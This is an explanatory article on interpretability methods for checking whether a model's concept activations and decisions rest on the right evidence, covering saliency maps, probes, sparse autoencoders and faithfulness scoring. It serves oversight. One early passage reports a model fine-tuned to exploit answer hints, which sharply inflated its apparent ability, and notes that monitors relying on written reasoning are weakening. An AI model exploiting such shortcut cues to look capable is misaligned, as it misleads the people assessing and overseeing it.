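# Locating where a concept fired in a model's input, to check that it relied on the right evidence

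## What the check is and the ideas it rests on

A neural network can reach a correct answer by relying on an irrelevant part of its input. One way to catch this is to look inside the network for the concept the answer should depend on, find the words or image regions where that concept became active, and compare them with the evidence a competent person would have used. The method is part of interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. It draws on two older techniques, one that maps which parts of an input affected an output and one that detects human concepts in a model's internal state.

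### The horse classifier

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs for testing whether programs can recognise twenty kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on this collection. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that describes many small regions of a picture, averages the descriptions into one long list of numbers, and scores that list with a fairly simple rule. The network did far better over all twenty classes, with a mean average precision (a standard measure of accuracy) of 72.12% against 59.99%, but the two were nearly level on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

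To see why, Bach and colleagues traced each classification back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the pixels so that the shares add up, at least approximately, to the score. The network's shares fell on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's fell on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the pictures came from Flickr and that for many years neither the competition's organisers nor the entrants had noticed the tags.

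A map like this is an estimate, and editing the pictures gave more convincing evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) cut the tag out of horse pictures. This considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly changed the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Their name for the fault comes from Clever Hans, a horse that around 1900 seemed able to count but was taking its cues from its master.

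Newer methods can make the same kind of mistake. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that the deep network, which had correctly relied on the horse in the horse pictures, recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) repeated the horse experiment with a different neural network and found that it had also learned the watermark. Ordinary test scores did not reveal these problems, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same peculiarities.

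There is a close parallel in language models. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, added a sentence to school mathematics problems in which the user suggests the correct answer. One small model, which they had fine-tuned to exploit such hints, solved 25.3% of the problems without the hint and 99.6% with it. Roughly three quarters of its correct answers therefore rested on the hint, and someone who saw only the answers would have greatly overestimated its mathematical ability.

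An overseer may not always catch this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Lindsey (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of its models' thinking now happens without being written down, which makes inspecting their internal states more urgent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

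### Tokens, activations and attention

Current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and images into patches (small squares). For each token or patch, it keeps a list of numbers called an activation, which each layer revises in turn until the last layer produces the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore labels every activation with its layer and token position. An investigator has to inspect a grid of these activations, and finding where in the grid a concept appears doesn't establish which words caused it to appear there.

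The reason is attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions. For each token, attention computes weights over the tokens it can draw on, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from their activations, and adds the result to the token's own activation. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. In most language models that write text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. After a few layers, the activation at a word describes both the word and much of its context. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls this context mixing.

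Estimates of mixing depend on how it is measured. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) traced activations back to the input tokens and found that, after the first layer, the token at the same position contributed a median of 30.6%. That token usually remained the largest single contributor, although in the last two layers another token contributed more in 30% of cases. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found less mixing. It compared what each attention step brings in from other positions with what the step preserves, and found that the incoming part was considerably less than half. The two papers measure different quantities, and even a small incoming share at each step can add up over many layers. If each of ten layers replaced a fifth of an activation with information from other positions, about a tenth of the original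 would be left, by a rough calculation that ignores any original information that later returns.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives a small example of how this mixing changes the credit each input word receives. A model is about to predict the word "time". The activations at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 points to that word's score. But half of the activation at the second position, and a quarter of the one at the third, came originally from the word "upon". The contribution of "upon" is therefore 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 points. Calculating this requires knowing how the lower layers mixed information across positions.

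Some positions may mainly store information about earlier text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work from 2024 arguing that models write a compressed summary of the preceding text at punctuation marks. If so, a concept can fire at a full stop, where no human reader would look for it.

### Reading a concept from an activation

An activation is a point in a space of many dimensions, and many human concepts seem to correspond, more or less, to directions in that space. A concept vector is such a direction, which researchers usually find by comparing activations from examples with and without the concept. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, give the usual definition of a concept score. For an activation *z* and a concept vector *v*, the score is the dot product

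*s* = *z* · *v*,

that is, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A positive score means that the activation points along the concept vector. The concept fires at a token or patch when the score there exceeds a threshold that the investigator has chosen, and the scores of all tokens or patches, laid over the input, make a concept map.

A probe, which is closely related to a concept vector, is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to tell whether some property is present. The weights of a linear probe form a direction, so they can also serve as a concept vector.

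Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, and each entry, called a feature, is again a direction. Someone must then look at the inputs on which a feature is active and decide what it stands for. That interpretation is a hypothesis, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats such features as candidates whose meaning and causal role still need testing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes another problem: because a sparse autoencoder works on one token position at a time, even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations. It tries averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation, which shortens the list but no longer shows where in the turn a feature was active.

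A saliency map shows how much each part of the input is likely to have affected an output. The heatmaps of the horse photographs were saliency maps. People easily confuse saliency maps with concept maps because both appear as coloured overlays on a text or an image. A concept map colours the places where the activation resembles a concept, whether or not the model went on to use that concept. Saliency maps usually don't show which concepts the model used to get from the input to the output.

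Concept maps are also noisy. Goldberg and colleagues show a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, with concept scores from a version of Llama, Meta's family of open models. The map for "animal" highlights the reflection, but so does the map for "person", although there is no person in the picture. Attention also spreads a concept to neighbouring patches and tokens, so when Goldberg and colleagues collected typical scores for patches and tokens that do not show a concept, they used only inputs in which the concept was wholly absent.

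### Three questions in one

In an invented example, a factory uses a model to sort messages by urgency, and the model marks this one as urgent: "From: Plant Safety Office. The pump on line 3 is leaking acid." The concept that should decide the label is danger. The right evidence, meaning the part of the input the decision should rest on by a standard set beforehand, is "is leaking acid". If most Safety Office messages in the training data were urgent, the sender is a shortcut cue, meaning that it predicts the answer without being a proper reason for it. A model that relies on the sender's name labels this message correctly, but it will make mistakes when a cleaner reports the same leak or when the Safety Office sends out its holiday rota.

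Now suppose that an overseer reads the danger concept at every token and finds that it fires on "leaking". This looks like an acquittal. But to ask where the concept fired is to ask three things at once:

1. Where can the concept be read? That is, at which tokens does the concept score exceed the threshold? A concept map answers this question and no other.
2. What in the input caused it to fire there? Call this the source. To find it one changes the message, for instance by putting in another sender and keeping the leak, and watches the score.
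3. Did the decision use it? Use is the causal effect of the concept's activation on the decision. To test for it one leaves the message alone, removes danger from the activations, and sees whether the model still answers "urgent".

The triage model could pass the first question and fail the other two. The sender's name comes early in the message, so attention can carry it forward to later words, and the danger concept may fire on "leaking" largely because of who is writing. The answer may also depend on a different direction that represents the Safety Office and is unrelated to danger. The overseer would see the same concept map as for a model that had read the message properly.

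The map can also make a sound model look faulty. The danger concept might fire on "pump" in an image-style model that attends in both directions, or on the final full stop in an ordinary language model. Either position looks wrong, but the concept may still have come from the leak, and the decision may rest on it. An overseer who judged by position alone would wrongly reject the model.

### Evidence that the questions come apart

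The horse classifier is still the clearest evidence for the second question. Its score for "horse" was high on pictures of horses, but on many of them the score came from the tag. Although this score is the model's output and not a concept inside it, the same logic applies. The gap between the first and third questions is less intuitive, and researchers have studied it for longer in language models.

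A property can easily be readable from a model's hidden state. In a deterministic model the input fixes every activation, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, so a hidden state holds only information that was already in the input. The important questions are how the model organises that information and whether it uses it. Many properties may be readable even though the model doesn't use them.

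Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could find a property that the model had no reason to use. The model's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large training set, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained models on these pairs, then trained a probe to read tense from the resulting sentence representations. With their simplest model, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained the same model on an equal amount of unfiltered data, the probe was right 82.36% of the time, so it found tense about equally well whether or not tense could help with the task.

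Much of that information had come in with ready-made word embeddings, lists of numbers for each word that an earlier training run had produced. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest model from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 60%. This explains where the surplus came from, but it does little to justify inferring that a model uses the information a probe can read, since nearly every language model in service today starts from extensive earlier training. Their models were older than transformers, or at least simpler, but the same gap between readable and used information appears in recent work. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model had picked the wrong candidate answer. In one setting, a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate.

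Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, and broke it down into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's own True-or-False answer was to it. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both lists. They then removed features from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. However, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output the most.

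The difference between the shared and probe-only features is smaller than in the headline figures. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and measured the effect on the other, the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The shared features still had the larger effect, but the probe-only features clearly had one too. An overseer who asks whether a decision used a concept should therefore expect a measure of how much it did, compared with the effect of a random set of features of the same size.

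## Writing down the right evidence and scoring a map against it

In the factory message, the right evidence was clearly "is leaking acid". An overseer should write that down before looking at the concept map, because after seeing the map they can think of a reason for almost any highlight. If "pump" is highlighted, they might reason that pumps are what leak. If "line 3" is highlighted, they might suppose that the line carries dangerous chemicals. They could even justify a highlight on the sender's name, since safety offices write about dangers. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites a cognitive science finding that people give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes someone has secretly manipulated.

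Specialists are also tempted to explain a map after seeing it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied concept vectors in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and noticed that the vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture. They suspected that the vectors were detecting sky, which would separate outdoor scenes from indoor ones. But a sky detector should respond to the whole sky, and these vectors responded to one spot, so the researchers guessed instead that the padding around the picture's edge had given the network information about position. Either explanation would satisfy someone who had only the map. If the overseer has already outlined the building, a response in the corner counts as a miss under either explanation.

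### Marked spans, forbidden regions and planted cues

The most direct way to record the right evidence is to mark it, as a span of words in a text or a mask over part of an image. This suits decisions based on something a person can point to. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) provides 31,433 masks over 1,000 photographs, for concepts that range from colours and textures to objects, actions and spatial relations. Existing datasets supplied 18,038 of the masks. Image-analysis programs proposed the rest, and Chen and colleagues kept a proposal only if at least two of three AI models chose it. When three people rated 500 of these decisions, 82.6% of the ratings were favourable and 12.7% unfavourable. Errors in masks like these affect any score measured against them.

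Some questions have no evidence that can be marked with a box. The annotation prompt in *RAVEC* (2026) includes the correct answer and an instruction to draw a tight box around one object, numeral or label that contributes to it, or to report that no such region exists. The option to report no region is worth copying, but the limit of one box isn't, because a question that compares two objects would have only half its evidence marked.

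Alternatively, the overseer can list what the decision must not rest on, such as the sender's name or the photographer's tag. A list of forbidden regions is quicker to write than a full account of the right evidence, and it suits cases where somebody already suspects a particular shortcut. However, it misses any shortcut that nobody thought to list. The overseer also cannot just forbid everything outside the mask. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) explains that a model can use background that has no bearing on the answer to remove noise from the part that does. For example, the background may reveal the lighting. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) creates this situation in artificial images, using smoothed noise to link the background to the shape that determines the label.

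A planted cue gives the overseer more control. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes adding a square to the top left corner of fox pictures and the top right corner of cat pictures, always outside the masks that mark the right evidence. A model trained on these pictures can tell foxes from cats by the square's position alone. If it does, the overseer knows exactly which part of the picture a map should highlight.

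But a model may not use a planted cue. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that the "true" evidence built into artificial data may not match what an imperfectly trained model has learned, and favors testing explanation methods on models whose workings are written by hand. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for crediting parts of an input, describes an easier remedy for text: insert known shortcut words, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and only then check whether the map ranks them near the top. The cue must also appear in the test input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to use a patch planted in its training pictures, but a saliency map of a misclassified test picture could not show the patch because that picture had none. Planted cues are therefore best for testing whether a mapping method can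 detect a shortcut at all, not for establishing what a deployed model relies on.

Checking whether a model relied on the right evidence requires separating the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes this distinction. An overseer needs the first set to judge the model and the second to judge the map. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic and Li, 2026) labels as evidence the image regions whose alteration changes a model's answers. Training on these labels gave good results, but they don't suit this check, because by that definition the copyright tag would count as strong evidence for a horse.

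### When the evidence has no single place

If the right answer is "no one was hurt" because the message mentions no injury, there is nothing to highlight. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases among its 1,157 questions about pictures, each of which requires an answer and a mask of the supporting evidence. For 314 questions, the picture contains no valid evidence, so an empty mask scores 1 and any other mask scores 0. The answer needs checking as well, because across all the models tested, 14.7% of responses to these questions recognised the problem and left the mask empty, but 21.8% left the mask empty and still gave a wrong answer.

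A map of a model's internal state usually highlights something. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asked models about objects that were not in the picture. When the missing object resembled something visible, average accuracy fell from 72.76% to 43.51%, and in the cases examined, attention stayed on the look-alike until the model answered. A careful person would also look there to rule it out, so the location alone doesn't show whether the model was checking the look-alike or mistaking it for the missing object.

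Attribution, the credit a method gives to each part of an input or activation, also works badly on absences. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by a known edit, and tested whether attribution methods ranked the sparse autoencoder features affected by the edit above random ones. It measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen affected feature scores above a random one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best methods reached 0.792 when the edit inserted something and 0.520 when it removed something. It is therefore safer to write a second message that does mention an injury and look at what changes.

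Some evidence is spread across the whole input. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found scattered attention in about 22% of correct answers, nearly all of them to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. A rule requiring a compact highlight would have given these answers lower scores. Recall, the share of the marked evidence that the map covers, is also a poor guide here. Chen and colleagues found that, for actions and spatial relations, the map values above half the maximum covered less than 5% of the marked area. They interpret this as reliance on a few cues instead of the whole scene, but a few cues can be enough. For example, one open umbrella may be enough to tell that the day was rainy. If a document states the decisive fact five times, the overseer should accept any one of the five passages.

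The evidence for a relation lies in more than one region. For a relation between two objects, Chen and colleagues sometimes built the mask from the boxes around both, to cover the area where they interact. Two contradictory sentences in a contract may be forty pages apart, so there the overseer should mark each sentence and require a hit on both, though two hits don't show that the model compared them. Pooling the marked words into one score can hide a miss. If one passage has 18 words and the other has 2, a map that covers only the longer one includes 90% of the marked words but misses the contradiction. Nasr Azadani and colleagues avoid this by matching regions one to one, adding up the overlaps and dividing by the number of marked or predicted regions, whichever is larger, which would give the same map a score of 0.5.

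Finally, the evidence the model relied on may not be in the input. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) shows that existing attribution methods fail when a supplied text repeats something the model learned in training. Testing with invented names and figures avoids most of this problem.

### Agreement with the annotation

Take a photograph of a horse in a field, cut into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The horse's mask has 20 patches. A concept map for "horse" exceeds its threshold on 30 patches, and 15 of these lie in the mask. The usual scores are:

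- **Precision**, the share of highlighted patches that lie in the mask: 15/30 = 0.50.
- **Recall**, the share of the mask that the map highlights: 15/20 = 0.75.
- **F1**, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.75/1.25 = 0.60.
- **Overlap**, or intersection over union, the number of patches in both the map and the mask divided by the number in either: 15/(30 + 20 − 15) = 0.43.

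Thirty patches chosen at random would hit the mask about three times, for a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.15, so this map is well above chance. On a single input, overlap equals F1/(2 − F1), so the two scores always rank maps in the same order and are not independent evidence. All four scores change with the threshold. Lowering it usually raises recall and reduces precision, and an overseer who picks the threshold after seeing the scores makes the map look better than it is. Average precision reduces this problem by combining precision over many thresholds.

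Two other scores use the strength of the map. The pointing game asks only whether the highest-scoring patch or pixel lies inside the mask, so a map can win it and be wrong everywhere else. The share of positive attribution inside the mask is

*μ* = *R*⁺(inside) / *R*⁺(total),

where *R*⁺ is the sum of the positive values. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, note that this measure assumes that the model detects the concept from the place where the concept is. It also ignores coverage, since a single bright patch on the horse's ear would score 1. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed a similar share for standard concept vectors in ResNet50, it averaged 0.161. Vectors trained directly on masks reached 0.231, which still left more than three quarters of the positive attribution outside the named object.

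Such figures are hard to interpret without the size of the mask, because a random map hits a larger mask more often. In *VIGOR*, random maps won the pointing game 4.9% of the time for objects and 17.3% for actions and relations, whose masks are larger. The models' maps showed the attention from each concept's word in a caption to the parts of the picture. Over all concepts, the best of 26 open models won the pointing game 38.7% of the time, against 5.7% for random maps, and the highest average precision was 31.2%, against 5.8%. The models did much better than chance, but their strongest attention usually fell outside the marked evidence.

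Scoring a model's own account of its evidence is different from scoring a map of its internals. Nasr Azadani and colleagues paired Gemini 3, a Google model since superseded, with a separate program that drew masks from the model's text prompts. When the picture contained the evidence, the pair answered 70.34% of questions correctly, but its masks had an average overlap score of only 13.75%. Training a model to point to evidence may do little to improve its internal maps. Chen and colleagues tested three models that others had trained to output the location of evidence, and none gained more than 0.2 points of average precision or 0.4 points on the pointing game.

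### Faithfulness to the model

Everything so far compares a map with a person's opinion. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formally distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how satisfying people find the explanation. The common tests of faithfulness edit the input and check how the output changes.

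Deletion removes parts of the input in the order the map ranks them, highest first. If the map is faithful the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the parts back in the same order, and here a large area is good. The other two scores treat the highlighted part *M* as a single block. If *f*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer on input *x*, then

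comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *M*),
sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*M* alone).

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) states that high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are the good results. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, because a score of zero means that the highlighted part was enough by itself.

Scoring a concept map also requires choosing which output to track. Goldberg and colleagues, who scored their maps against annotations and by insertion and deletion, tracked how closely the model's activations aligned with a concept. Motzkus and colleagues removed pixels and tracked both the detected object's score and the concept's share of the attribution. A good alignment result is therefore evidence about where in the input the concept came from, but not about whether the model used it in its decision.

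Neither high agreement nor high faithfulness implies the other. A program that outlines horses would agree perfectly with the masks, whichever classifier it was supposed to explain. A faithful map of the Fisher vector classifier highlights the copyright tag and barely overlaps the horse, which is what an overseer needs to see. Low agreement may mean a bad model or a bad map, and only a faithfulness test can distinguish the two.

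For the same reason, choosing a mapping method by its agreement with the annotation is risky. Chen and colleagues tried several methods and chose attention because it matched the masks best. If the models were relying on shortcuts, a more faithful method would have matched the masks less well and been rejected. Some of the masks, especially those for colours and edges, also came from models' attention maps. In support of their choice, models that scored better on *VIGOR* also tended to do better on tests of whether a model describes things that aren't in the picture, with a correlation of 0.70 across 16 models.

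Faithfulness scores can also mislead because deleting part of an input creates one that the model has probably never met. Deleting "is leaking acid" leaves "The pump on line 3", which is not a sentence, and greying out 30 patches leaves a hole in the horse. The model's confidence may drop because the input is strange, regardless of what information was removed. Sarpong and Commey report that this effect alone can account for an apparently good faithfulness score. One remedy, called remove and retrain, is to delete the highlighted parts throughout the dataset, train a new model, and compare its loss of accuracy with the loss from random deletions. This takes a lot of compute and tests the new model rather than the one under audit. Another remedy is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, but that model then needs checking too.

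Artificial data allow a cleaner solution. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of cartoon birds assembled from beaks, wings and other parts. Its training pictures include birds with missing parts, so removing a wing produces the kind of picture the model was trained on. The change in output is then a fair measure of how important the wing is to that model, even if the model is often wrong.

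No score has settled whether a map is faithful on ordinary data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions and results vary across tasks and models. Sarpong and Commey find that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another, and they recommend reporting several metrics along with their disagreements.

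### The same scores from a model that cheats

The earlier image of a horse in a field could also have a copyright tag in the corner, covering 2 of the 15 highlighted patches outside the mask. One model bases its answer on the horse. Another can recognise the horse, so its horse concept fires on the same patches, but it bases its answer on the tag. Both maps have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.75, an F1 of 0.60 and an overlap of 0.43. If the strongest patch is on the horse's head, both also count as hits in the pointing game.

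Comprehensiveness may not separate them either. Blanking all 30 highlighted patches removes the animal's most visible parts and the tag together, so both models lose confidence. To tell the models apart, the overseer has to blank the horse and the tag separately. The honest model's confidence might fall from 0.95 to 0.20 without the horse but stay at 0.94 without the tag, while the cheating model's might stay at 0.93 without the horse but fall to 0.25 without the tag. *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind in training. It neutralises the region around the relevant object and compares the loss of support for the answer with the loss from neutralising matched regions elsewhere in the picture.

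## Building a concept detector and reading it at every token or patch

The comparison of the two horse models used a ready-made "horse" detector, but in practice an overseer has to build one. A detector can do well on a test set and still respond to whatever usually accompanies the concept, or miss most places where the concept appears.

### From examples to scores

Suppose an overseer wants a detector for the concept of danger in the factory's message-sorting model. They collect messages that describe a danger and messages that don't, run the model on all of them, and save the activations at one layer. They then need a direction that separates the two groups of activations.

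The simplest method is to subtract averages. If *μ*⁺ is the average activation of the examples with the concept and *μ*⁻ the average of those without it, the concept vector is

*v* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues scale this vector to length 1 and put the threshold halfway between the scores of the two averages:

*t* = ½(*μ*⁺ · *v* + *μ*⁻ · *v*).

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1) for danger and (1, 1) for no danger. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to *v* = (1, 0). The two averages score 3 and 1, so the threshold is 2. A token with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which exceeds the threshold, so it fires. Its second number doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there.

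Logistic regression is the more common choice. It learns a vector *v* and an offset *b* that turn an activation into a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*·*z* + *b*)).

Training lowers the average loss, which is −log *p* for an example with the concept and −log(1 − *p*) for one without it. A confident mistake produces a large loss, so unusual examples can move the vector substantially. The detector predicts the concept when *v* · *z* + *b* is above zero, or equivalently when the concept score *v* · *z* is above −*b*.

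A detector's accuracy on its training examples is very weak evidence that it detects the concept. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied the image classifier ResNet50, logistic regression on the network's activations perfectly separated 50 pictures with a concept from 50 without it, for each of 148 concepts. Each activation contains far more numbers than there were pictures, so many directions separate the two groups, and different training algorithms find different ones.

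An overseer can also pick a ready-made direction from a sparse autoencoder. Goldberg and colleagues discarded features that were active on nearly every input or on almost none, then found the remaining feature that best detected each concept. This avoids fitting a vector, but finding the right feature still requires labelled examples, and published autoencoders cover only a few models and layers.

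Labels often apply to a whole message rather than to individual words, in which case the overseer can average the activations over the message before fitting the vector. Because the dot product is linear, the score of the average activation equals the average of the tokens' scores, so the overseer can use the same vector to score each token. But training fits only the average, so it doesn't ensure that the high scores fall on the right words.

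The choice of layer also matters. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B by testing an early version of their probe on held-out examples. Goldberg and colleagues found that concepts became easier to separate with depth, then levelled off in the middle layers. But accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to use. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers of ResNet50 where nudging the activations toward "dog" did not particularly favour dog breeds. They suspect the vectors there captured the concept poorly, even though the examples were easy to separate.

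Another reason to be wary of late layers when checking location is that attention has had more chances to move information away from the words it came from. A sensible procedure is to compare a few layers on labelled examples where the concept's location is known, then choose a layer before looking at any of the decisions under audit.

### Detectors that learn the surroundings

If most of the overseer's danger messages come from the Plant Safety Office, the sender's name will separate the two groups almost as well as danger does. The vector will then partly represent the Safety Office. Testing it on more messages from the same collection won't reveal the problem, for the same reason that ordinary test scores didn't reveal the reliance on copyright tags.

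Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a detector can do on surroundings alone. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse", ran it on other pictures without horses, and kept 50 that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to tell those 50 from ordinary pictures without horses. Although their training pictures never contained the concept, these second probes detected it in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74% across the 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

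The two vectors for each concept were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Sinks and toilets tend to appear in the same rooms, and the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

The similarity is weaker evidence against the ordinary probes than it appears. The ordinary probe selected the other probe's training pictures, so some resemblance was inevitable. A cow that a horse probe flags also shares features with a horse that aren't part of the background. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without training on a single example of the concept, so accuracy alone can't certify a detector. It doesn't measure how much of the ordinary probes' accuracy came from the background.

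A more direct test is to change the background. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that did not contain the concept, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Some of that loss may have occurred because the edited pictures looked odd, but vectors trained on object masks lost much less accuracy. The table compares several ways of fitting a vector. The last column gives the share of the positive score that fell inside the object's mask.

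| How the vector was fitted | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Logistic regression, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Masks, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of the logistic and mask vectors, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

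A layer of ResNet50 keeps a grid of positions, and an ordinary probe learns separate weights for each one, so it can learn that something in the upper left corner predicts a building. Using the same weights at every position prevents this, and it improved the share inside the object for every method except the one trained on masks alone. An overseer who scores every token of a transformer with a single vector *v* is already using the same weights at every position.

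Averaging the logistic and mask vectors gave the best compromise. It was as accurate as any other method on normal pictures and did better than logistic regression alone on the other two measures. However, it requires masks, which suit objects better than ideas like danger. Vectors trained on masks also tend to respond to texture. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while ordinary vectors responded to wheels and stretches of road.

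Difference of means did worst on new backgrounds. It works well with few examples, but adding more hardly improves it. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one exception barely moves the average. Logistic regression can make use of such exceptions, so the overseer should look for some. For the danger detector, these would include leaks reported by cleaners as positive examples and the Safety Office's holiday rota as a negative one.

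To see what a vector has learned, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues draw a map of its score. If the layer has *N* positions, the value at position *i* is

*φᵢ* = *vᵢ* · *zᵢ* + *b*/*N*,

where *vᵢ* and *zᵢ* are the parts of the vector and of the activation that belong to that position. Each position gets an equal share of the offset, so the values add up exactly to the probe's total score. Without the offset, a map can come out positive everywhere or negative everywhere and be useless to look at. The researchers then keep only the positive values and enlarge and smooth the map to fit the picture. It was this map that exposed the "building" vectors' response to the upper corners, which their other ways of visualising a vector did not easily reveal.

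It is also possible to subtract the unwanted part. If *v*ᶠ is the vector trained on false alarms and both vectors have length 1, the corrected vector is

*v* − (*v*ᶠ · *v*) *v*ᶠ.

For "car", this made the vegetation and road much less prominent in computer-generated pictures that strongly activate the vector. But the subtraction removes everything the two vectors share, including any genuine part of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that subtracting several unwanted vectors could help, but note that this assumes subtraction works better than training with more difficult counterexamples.

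Text detectors have the same weakness. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, those that could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write the training examples, but its first attempts relied too much on particular words. They then asked it to invent situations first and write messages about them in varied styles, and removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from telltale words. The probe still flagged a question about taking a food delivery out through the emergency exit doors, but no longer did so when they deleted "emergency".

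### Most of the concept's tokens look like background

A detector that has learned the right concept may still locate it poorly within an input. Goldberg and colleagues compared scores for patches and tokens labelled as showing a concept with scores for those from inputs without it. In pictures of household surfaces and materials, only about 40% of the labelled patches scored above the 98th percentile of the unrelated ones, even at the best layer, and the rest were hard to tell from background. In a text labelled as expressing joy, a few words scored very high, while many others scored no higher than words outside the text.

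The few very high scores are much more informative. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens and patches SuperActivators and trace them to attention. Some attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each compute their own weights, both look for a concept and write more of it into the activation. In an idealised version of such a head, the concept score *sᵢ* of token *i* changes from one layer to the next as

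*sᵢ*(new) = *sᵢ* + *λ* Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ* *sⱼ*, with *αᵢⱼ* proportional to e^(*γ* *sᵢ* *sⱼ*).

Here *αᵢⱼ* is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and *λ* and *γ* are positive numbers that measure the strength of the head. A token with a high score attends more to other high-scoring tokens, so its score increases more.

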